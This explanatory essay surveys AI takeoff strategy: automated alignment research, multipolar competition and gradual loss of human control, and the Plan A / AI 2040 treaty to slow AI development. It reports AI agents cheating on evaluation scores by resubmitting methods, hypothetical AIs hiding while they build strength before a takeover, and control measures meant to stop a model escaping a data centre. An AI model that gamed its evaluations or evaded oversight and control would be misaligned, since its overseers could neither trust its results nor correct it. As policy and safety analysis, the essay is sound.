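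The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training closed. A model that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests for each fault using the geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives 40%, and a zero on any test gives zero overall.

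According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour.

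A smaller experiment resembled the proposed chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the somewhat stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the study did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

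The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating produced a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

People had already identified all ten faults and learned to measure them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, worry about research for which no such measure exists. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AI could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Somebody has to judge what a set of tests implies about a system that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter. Human judgement about this is unreliable, so training agents to win approval could leave hidden errors,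 as Shlegeris's critic feared it would in commercial systems.

Bowkis and colleagues think that even correct results could together create false confidence. If ten experiments each have a 10% chance of being misleading and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. That chance could be 10% if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and ten thousand copies of one researcher would have this problem in an extreme form.

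The August study also gives some support to starting early, because its agents relied heavily on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once. If later agents work the same way, research done before the warning period will make them more useful during it.

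The agents could also try so many methods because each took only half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and they expect researchers to need many long runs to observe them. If each attempt took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts, and about 17 such searches would fit in a decade, one after another.

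## The view that competition among matched powers is the main danger

Some researchers think people could lose control of AI even if alignment research succeeds well enough that each of the five companies in the invented history can make its systems do roughly what it wants. They think competition among the companies and their governments could cause this. Evenly matched rivals can accept only a small alignment tax, and they are under the same pressure to give up human control, since whoever keeps people in charge longest loses customers or military strength to the others. On this view, the main danger comes from millions of partly aligned systems, each useful enough that its owner has no reason to switch it off, rather than from one badly misaligned system.

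### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

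A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 no team minds who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays behind only if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e, so the leader has to cut its safety to Δ/e to stay in front. The second team never wins, but the closer it is, the less safe the leader becomes. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70% for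 a gap of 0.3 and 90% for a gap of 0.1.

Extra teams usually make this worse. When capabilities are public, adding teams in the same range shrinks the average gap between the top two. With μ = 2, that gap is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. When nobody knows any capabilities, adding teams gives each one less to lose by cutting corners. A team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, and one of five equal teams would have won only a fifth of the time anyway.

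The formulas give these chances of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the figures in the bottom row to 23% and 45%. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams increase the risk. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

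The companies in the invented history would be close to the bottom row, since they can test each other's products and hire each other's staff. Secrecy would lower the risk in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to agree.

The model fits a slow takeoff imperfectly because in it the first AI ends the race and each team chooses its safety level only once. In a takeoff lasting eleven years, the company in second place still sells its product, and a company whose system fails may lose customers to a more careful one. Rivals also compete again every few months, so each can reward the others for restraint or punish them for abandoning it. The model is more relevant to the end of a long takeoff, when someone may believe that the next system will bring a decisive strategic advantage.

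### Losing control without a winner

People might also lose control gradually, without anybody winning. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how this could happen if people fail to solve alignment but avoid a sudden disaster. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. By testing a thousand messages, a campaign can learn which one persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it gives an advantage to whoever pursues measurable goals.

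Institutions would then get steadily better at meeting targets that only roughly match what people want. A police force told to reduce complaints might eventually do so by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. At first, people would notice such problems and choose a better measure. Later, the system would become too complicated for them to correct without AI, and the AI helping them would also have learned to meet some easily measured target.

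Competition matters here because it puts anyone who stops at a disadvantage. Christiano expects that some states may really slow down, but that they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In his scenario, people elsewhere are meanwhile getting richer, and educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong, much as nobody in the invented history notices what happens in 2042.

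*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies the claim this argument most depends on, which is that machine learning will make measurable goals much easier to pursue than other goals. Human institutions already find them easier, so machine learning would have to widen the gap well beyond what it is today. The critique raises three objections to Christiano's story but calls none of them decisive. Other readers doubted that the world could stay in a state of partial control for long. If people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they could undo the damage by using it to reason better and build more aligned systems. If they couldn't undo it, they would soon lose control altogether.

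Christiano partly agreed. He thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he was describing what failure would look like if they didn't. He also thought that perhaps only a year or so would pass between people losing the ability to steer society and an obvious takeover by machines. The visible part of this slow failure could therefore be short, even at the end of a long warning period.

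The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more of the blame on competition itself. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. For example, a group of friends walking to a restaurant will still get there if different people lead at different times, and anyone who stops to look in a shop window will hurry to catch up.

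Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies begin using software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade with each other too fast for people to follow, and eventually they can mine, build and repair everything they need themselves. They still sell people cheap goods, so no court can find that they have harmed consumers. By the time everyone realises that the companies are not working for human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

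Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In the first, software replaces managers before engineers, and in the second it replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of being bypassed, and regulators demand more detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or become unimportant. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular company would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

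In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked when a company that really served its shareholders would start to act against them. He argued that such a company could automate everything, compete as hard as any other, and then give its owners the proceeds. If food and air were running out, its AI managers would try to secure them for the owners. He thought protecting what people value would take only a very small part of such an economy's output.

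Critch replied that the company's board would give up its control in small steps. At first, the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the system to go ahead without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop, and competition law might forbid such an agreement. He also argued that alignment is a matter of degree and that small errors compound. If every decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions.

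But the losses multiply like this only if nobody corrects them. Christiano and Critch's underlying disagreement is about how much correction would slow a company down. If a board could keep its company on course by spending one day a month on review, the company would lose about 3% of its time, which competitors might not be able to exploit. If the board had to review every decision, the company would soon go out of business. Neither Christiano nor Critch estimated the slowdown, which probably depends on how good the tools for checking AI become.

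### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to states and culture. They think institutions serve people as well as they do now partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because institutions can't function without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies make what people want largely because people have money to spend, which they have largely because companies need their work.

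States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and give citizens less influence. A state that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used AI for its police and army would hardly need its citizens.

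Competition pushes companies and states to hand more power to AI. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose to companies that don't, and states that rely on people for defence or administration would lose ground to states that rely more on AI. People would also stop preparing for work they expect machines to take over. If fewer people train as accountants because AI may soon do the job, companies will have even more reason to use AI.

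People could lose most of their influence without getting poorer. If the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 6%, workers still earn the same total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute disempowerment if AI companies used their much larger budgets to outbid people for land and energy, making food unaffordable.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to control another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, would move the problem rather than solve it. Citizens who once paid for the state would depend on it for their living when it needed them less than ever. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion. This could all happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, so they think aligning individual systems isn't enough.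 They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

The most doubtful step is that all these safeguards would weaken together before people repaired any of them. Oil states are only partial evidence for it. Norway had well-established democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. That suggests strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue, although Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. In a takeoff lasting a decade or more, people would lose their economic importance gradually, and for much of that time they could still strike or vote for parties that promised to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI systems make. People could use such figures to notice the loss while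 they still had some power to respond.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a similar account by Kasirzadeh. It notes that gradual scenarios assume, explicitly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. If most people were losing their income and influence, society might become too unstable to keep building chip factories and power stations, or the government might restrict AI to prevent a revolt. Either could interrupt progress before people had lost control for good. But in a world of matched powers, an interruption in one country would not necessarily stop the others, and it would leave that country weaker.

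### Whether a balance among AI systems would last

Even if people and AI got through the takeoff together, the arrangement might not last. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, the LessWrong writer Raemon grants nearly all of the optimists' assumptions. In the scenario, experiments on AI of roughly human ability give useful information about stronger systems, and defensive systems detect and stop attempts at runaway self-improvement. AI is moderately likely to be somewhat kind, and the new economy at first sets Earth aside as a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority is in charge.

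The guess that most biological humans would still be gone 10 to 80 years later rests on an argument about natural selection, which Raemon takes largely from Hanson. AI systems can copy and modify themselves. Some lineages will be "grabby", meaning they try to take as many resources as they can, and these will end up with more resources and descendants than the rest. Suppose, for example, that grabby systems start with 1% of all resources and expand by 20% a year, while everyone else's resources grow by 10%. After about 53 years, the grabby systems hold half. At first, nobody has to lose anything, because the solar system has plenty of unused material. Once that runs out, the grabby systems can grow only by taking what others have, and people would be slow and weak competitors.

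Raemon says the kinder systems could solve this problem by agreeing to prevent it, but they would have to do so while they were still dominant. If AI thinks hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, a one-year delay could allow many generations of selection. The conclusion therefore depends on the kinder systems acting too late, and Raemon gives no strong reason to expect that of systems intelligent enough to see the danger. He says he is only moderately confident, and he considers both 80 years and his optimistic starting assumptions very unrealistic.

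One reader replied that nobody could plan that far ahead. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen trains and steamships but not all their later consequences, and trying to control those consequences in advance might have made things worse. The reader favoured muddling through, but did not claim that it was likely to work. The objection is a fair one to detailed plans, but it is less convincing as a reason to do nothing about a specific danger that people can already describe.

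Seth Herd expects trouble much sooner, and from people. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he assumes that developers succeed in building AI that obeys its owners. He thinks they will prefer obedience to an AI that pursues everyone's good, since it is probably easier to achieve and the people in charge like power. If nobody prevents others from building such systems, he expects more and more people to own one that can improve itself. Eventually, he thinks, an owner will tell their AI to hide while it builds up its strength, and then take over.

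Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins, so even a peaceful owner has a reason to strike before somebody worse does. The risk of an attack rises with the number of owners. If each has an independent 1% chance of attacking each year, five owners have about a 61% chance of getting through ten years without an attack, while fifty have less than a 1% chance. Herd concedes that a handful of governments might keep the peace for a time, as the nine nuclear powers have so far, but he doubts they could do so indefinitely.

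The argument depends on attack being easier than defence, and on somebody being able to prepare an attack cheaply or secretly. A secret project would start with a small share of the world's computers and factories, while others would have the rest and similar AI to help them search for it. In a slow takeoff, the project would have to improve much faster than all of them. That would be hard while progress depended on data centres that use as much electricity as a city, but easier if a small group could make rapid progress with little hardware.

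After discussing the argument with readers, Herd concluded that the first group with such an AI would probably try to stop everyone else from building one, even at the risk of war. He hopes that the leading governments will instead declare a joint halt and share the benefits. If he is right, evenly matched powers have reason both to attack one another early and to make an agreement.

### The case for keeping power divided

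The alternative to many powers is one power, which many people consider worse. The arguments in *Gradual Disempowerment* can also support their view. A ruler with an obedient AI army would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order or workers who might strike. If that ruler controlled the whole world, nobody outside could help the victims or give them refuge, and no foreign country could show them a better way to live. Several matched powers could at least prevent any one of them from making its mistakes permanent everywhere, though each might still mistreat its own people.

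Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes to make such a world safer through *defensive acceleration* (d/acc). This means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and protection against infectious disease, so that people don't need a dominant authority to keep them safe. The proposal addresses Herd's argument, since an owner has little reason to strike first if the strike will probably fail. Raemon accepts that defence might have the advantage for a while, but doubts that any defence on Earth could hold out against somebody who had taken the resources of other stars. If he is right, defensive acceleration gains time but doesn't make the balance permanent. The extra time would still be valuable to people who expect to use it to solve alignment.

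*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) gives a more general reason to think that people could keep their share of influence among many AI systems. The idea comes from game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Applied to AI, the assumption is that a group of people with aligned AI could do whatever an unaligned AI with similar resources could do to gain influence over the long-term future. If aligned systems control 90% of the world's resources and unaligned systems 10%, people should be able to keep roughly 90% of the influence.

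Christiano uses "influence" to mean resources that people can eventually put toward whatever they turn out to want. They could decide later which future is best, as long as they didn't fall behind in the meantime.

For this to work, aligned AI has to be about as capable as unaligned AI, so the alignment tax must be small. People also have to care about the long term as much as their rivals do. If people spend half of their 90% share on living well now while the unaligned systems invest everything, 45 and 10 are left for the future, and people's share falls to 82%. Christiano considers this a one-time loss. The researcher Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value, since on reflection they might wish they had cared more about the future.

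Wei Dai's more serious objection is that an AI that accepts correction will also respect its owner's mistakes, while an unaligned AI can pursue a subtle plan for decades without having to explain it to anyone. An owner who can't understand the plan can't tell an AI to copy it. Christiano answered that the owner could give a much broader instruction, such as to gain resources and keep them under the owner's control. Wei Dai suspected him of using two ideas of what the owner wants, a narrow one to show that the AI is safe and a broad one to show that it can compete. Christiano said he meant what people would want after reflection. His answer works only if an AI can judge this correctly when its owner can't, which is itself a large part of the alignment problem.

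Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Some strategies are useless to people even if they understand them perfectly. An unaligned AI that doesn't need to breathe could threaten to poison the air, but people could hardly make the same threat. And no one can copy a first strike that has already succeeded. Strategy stealing is therefore most plausible in a world where influence depends on growth, and much less plausible in one where a single attack can determine who has influence.

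Even where the assumption holds, people are protected only as a group, and only against unaligned AI. The owners of the aligned 90% may be rival companies and states, and they can copy each other's strategies too. If one of them gains an advantage by removing human checks, the others can remove theirs.

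## The view that the decade has to be made by agreement

Some researchers think there won't be a decade of warning unless governments agree to create one. They expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a year or two if nobody intervenes. That would leave too little time to fix faults in deployed systems or finish alignment research.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranks possible responses by how much political will they need. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team with little support from its company and limited computing power, and in Plan E hardly anyone makes an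 effort. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

Plans B and C get their extra time from a lead over rivals, so evenly matched powers can gain years only by slowing down together. After considering how likely each plan was and how much risk it left, Greenblatt still concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D. Nine months later, he and five co-authors made a detailed case for Plan A.

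### The deal in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such an agreement year by year. In 2029, the US and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a forecast. It doesn't expect governments to follow the recommendation, but it tries to predict what would happen if they did.

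Thomas Larsen and his co-authors think companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. They expect the leading company to be only slightly ahead and doubt that it would slow down alone. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario simply assumes that America has wise leaders, but it is meant to show every other government behaving as it would in reality. The post suggests China might agree because it has similar worries about losing control, and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

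Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, all of them in the US, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. Inspectors then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use a power station's worth of electricity, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, each country moves its chips to licensed data centres, where the other's auditors can check what the chips are computing.

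Alexander thinks engineers would need one to two years to get the monitoring equipment ready. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed one of the authors, report that the first equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars. Each country, rather than a global regulator, would regulate its own companies, and the other countries could see whether it was doing so.

Governments and companies are already building some of this machinery to keep chips away from China. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes a tool that shows where Nvidia's data-centre chips are. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will require many foreign cloud companies to install it. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a US House committee has approved a bill that would require location tracking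 for exported advanced chips. These measures show that tracking chips is practical, but Plan A also requires Chinese auditors to learn what American chips are computing, which is harder and much less welcome in Washington.

### How companies would go on using AI

Under Plan A, companies would continue to train and sell AI. The two governments would set a limit on how capable the systems may be, raise it together, and make the results available to customers everywhere. They would raise the limit quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade, when systems would be about as capable as the most brilliant people.

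The plan uses this level because such systems could do a lot of useful research but might still be weak enough to contain. Today's alignment methods might more or less work on them. If those methods failed, the plan would fall back on *control*, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. The connections out of each data centre would be so slow that copying a model through them would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and AI from rival companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would also deliberately make some misaligned systems, under close guard, to see whether they could break out.

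Millions or even billions of these systems would then work on alignment and other problems. This resembles the earlier proposal to have each generation of AI help align the next, except that competition would no longer force anyone to build the next generation before the current one was safe.

Most people would still see rapid change during the slowdown. In Plan A's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. AI takes over most office work, and governments pay everyone a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Kokotajlo told Semafor's *View* that he and his co-authors were "not exactly de-growthers". But people would depend on a state that no longer needed their work, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues warned about, and delaying superintelligence by ten years would not delay that problem.

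Such fast growth could also upset the balance between the two powers. If their economies started out equal, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. The governments in the scenario therefore confine most of this growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give AI the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people still decide everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says this timing is mainly for the sake of the story. If the AI systems thought they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would let them take that long.

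### Why the authors don't want a longer delay

The main reason given for finishing within a decade or two is that the deal may not last. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares the deal with arms control agreements. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

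Secret projects are another reason. If inspectors miss 1.5% of the chips, a government could use them to train a dangerous military AI. The paper calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so an open programme that finished sooner would stay ahead.

Training also takes fewer chips over time. Suppose training a dangerous system takes a million chips today and the number halves every year. After ten years it would take about a thousand, which a government could hide in an ordinary building, and after twenty it would take one. Verification would then be impossible. Governments could delay this decline by restricting research and chip production, but stopping it completely might require either authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

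Alexander adds a reason against delay that the main text leaves out. Advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so each year of waiting prolongs those dangers. He expects this to matter more as alignment research progresses and the danger from AI falls.

### Why the length of the delay matters less than its use

One of the co-authors would rather judge a slowdown by how much relevant safety research people do during it and how large an alignment tax they can bear. He argues that the number of years gained is a poor measure.

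How much research a delay allows depends on when it happens. The co-author thinks alignment may require hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed, which only capable AI could fit into a decade. Research on weak systems may also be of little use for later ones. He says that if there had been a long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers would have had to throw away most of their findings.

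Suppose one group pauses for ten years with weak AI that doesn't speed up its research, and only a fifth of what it learns applies to later systems. It has done two years of useful work. Another group slows down for five years with AI that makes its research ten times as fast, and four fifths of what it learns applies to later systems, so it has done forty years of useful work. These figures are invented, but they show how the shorter slowdown could produce far more useful work.

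The alignment tax matters because safer methods may need more computing power. Many of today's systems reason in written words, which lets people look for signs of bad intentions. A system that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. The governments could ban such systems and let companies use more chips to reach the same level of ability. If reasoning in words took three times the computing power, a company in a race might not be able to use it without falling behind, but under the deal its rivals would have to use it too. Plan A is largely a way of getting evenly matched companies to accept such a tax together.

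He gives his own estimates of the chance of a great future:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A well | 95% |
| Crude ten-year slowdown, with strict limits on computing power and no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are personal judgements, and no experiment or historical record supports them directly. They imply that doing a slowdown well matters even more than having one, since going from no slowdown to a crude one adds 30 percentage points and going from a crude one to a good one adds another 45. The co-author thinks an early or badly run slowdown could even make things worse by using up the political will for a better one, letting competitors catch up, or leaving a large stock of unused chips for a later race.

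### How long a deal might last

Another co-author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or badly degrading in its first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6.7% a year, and the deal has about a 71% chance of lasting five years. The first co-author also estimates a risk of about 20% that a secret project overtakes the open programme, or comes close enough to force the governments to abandon their pace. These estimates are also personal judgements.

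The 95% in the table appears to be the chance of a great future if the deal lasts. If the deal fails half the time, and failure leaves people with the same 20% chance as no slowdown, the overall chance is 57.5%. If failure leaves them with only 5%, the overall chance is 50%. The deal is well worth trying even on the worse assumption, but quoting the 95% alone makes it look much safer than its proponents think it is.

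At the same yearly rate, finishing the research in five years instead of ten would raise the chance that the deal lasts long enough from 50% to 71%, so how the early years are used matters. The constant rate is a simplification, however. A treaty may be most fragile at the start, before inspectors have earned any trust, or near the end, when both sides are close to superintelligence and have the most to gain from cheating.

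### Publishing the research

Plan A requires companies to publish almost all their training code and methods, while keeping the finished models secret. Outside researchers could then check the companies' safety claims, and regulators in different countries could compare their rules. Dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. A company would also have less reason to make its AI more capable, since competitors could copy any improvement.

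A secret project could copy it too. One of the co-authors compared three policies, on the assumption that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from the computing power that goes into training:

| Policy | Share of progress that secret projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all research | 38% | 90% |
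| Isolated auditors publish censored reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

He prefers publication because secret projects would still be short of chips, and because he doesn't want to trust a small, isolated group of experts with such difficult decisions. Companies would have less reason to pay for safety research if everyone could use the results, so he would subsidise it. Another possibility is to let a company that invents a safety method temporarily sell a more capable model than its rivals are allowed to sell.

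In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic argued that this was backwards. Somebody might discover how to train AI so efficiently that modest hardware was enough for superintelligence, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. The critic wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, much as governments have done with radar and nuclear weapons, and to punish anyone who spread it.

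One of the plan's defenders replied that Plan A is meant to slow the discovery of better methods. He was open to stricter rules if politicians would support them, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient method that nobody else knew. Each could run it secretly on hardware that the other would never find. The critic admitted that this would be very bad news and valued secrecy mainly for the delay. An efficient method would therefore eventually defeat either policy, but publication would make it available to everyone at once.

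### Chips that could speed up a later race

Plan A allows many more data centres to be built, because researchers need computing power for safety work and for methods with a high alignment tax. Governments can also guard chips more easily than ideas. But if the deal collapses, the same chips could make the new race faster than the one the deal interrupted. The co-author who defends the extra chips accepts that this hardware overhang could make a failed deal worse than no deal.

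The authors propose putting the chips where their owners can't defend them. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the US. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves, set aside in proportion to their strength before the deal. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction". They think data centres farther from the rival would be more dangerous, because a government might try to defend them and start a war.

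Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres may invite the attack they are supposed to prevent. Nuclear weapons deter a first strike because enough of them would survive to strike back. The data centres wouldn't survive, so a government might seize or sabotage them early, or destroy them because of a false alarm. He also objects that *AI 2040* treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and overlooks their interests as countries.

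A government with a secret project might benefit from attacking, even though it would capture only ruins and lose its own data centres as well. Suppose it has hidden 0.5% of the world's computing power, the figure one author considers likely for a well-run Chinese project, and the two reserves together hold 5%. Once the data centres are gone, the hidden chips make up about 9% of what remains. The reserves would still be much larger, but the secret project would be a more serious competitor than before. The scheme therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips at the outset.

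### Halting development instead

MIRI would stop much sooner. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also starts with a coalition led by the US and China and relies on tracking chips, because the parties don't trust each other. But it would limit the number of calculations anyone may use to train a system and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using today's beneficial AI.

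Plan A would use increasingly capable AI to solve alignment, but MIRI considers it unsound to trust unaligned AI with that task. If AI can't help and people need 50 years to solve alignment, Plan A ends decades too early. If AI can help, a halt gives up the most useful assistants people have, and the treaty has to last much longer. A deal with a 6.7% chance of collapsing each year has only about an 18% chance of lasting 25 years and a 3% chance of lasting 50.

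*AI 2040* includes an alternative called Plan S, which aims for a halt of more than 25 years. One of the authors said in the discussion that it might be better than Plan A. A reader wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, for instance by genetic means, so that they could solve problems that present researchers can't. An author replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population would probably take more than sixty years. Enhancing a few people would be quicker, but some of them might build superintelligence sooner.

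The danger of a treaty breaking down also depends on how many chips it has left in place. Another reader suggested destroying a large share of existing chips at the start of a pause. If a treaty cut the world's stock by 90% and stopped new production, any later race would begin with a tenth of today's hardware. A breakdown would then be less dangerous than under Plan A, but governments and companies would have to accept a far larger loss at the start.

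A person who had worked on *AI 2040* proposed a compromise in which research continues but governments sharply restrict the supply of chips. He guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. The restriction would leave less hardware for a later race, but also less for safety research, and more efficient training methods would gradually weaken its effect.

### What Washington would give up

American companies are ahead, so an enforced tie requires more of the US than of China. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down. In October 2026, he announced a task force to keep America in the lead in superintelligence, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. AI still topped the agenda for his September meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

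Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They would extend America's lead over China before giving any of it away, which would give America more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Meanwhile, they would develop the technology that any agreement would need. This would keep a deal possible without committing anyone to it. But a larger lead might convince the US government that it doesn't need a deal, and the Chinese government that it should hurry.

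The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead is worth much less than it appears. If the American companies win but can't control what they have built, the US loses along with everyone else. On Greenblatt's figures, a lead provides at most three years for safety work, while an agreement provides about ten. So a government that worries mainly about losing control of AI should be willing to give up the lead for an agreement. One that worries mainly about Chinese power, and thinks alignment will be easy, has much less reason to.

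### Who would hold the power

Several critics called Plan A's chip controls an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections, and data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts about their work. He compares this with American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which also require factories and pharmacies to register and allow inspections. He guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

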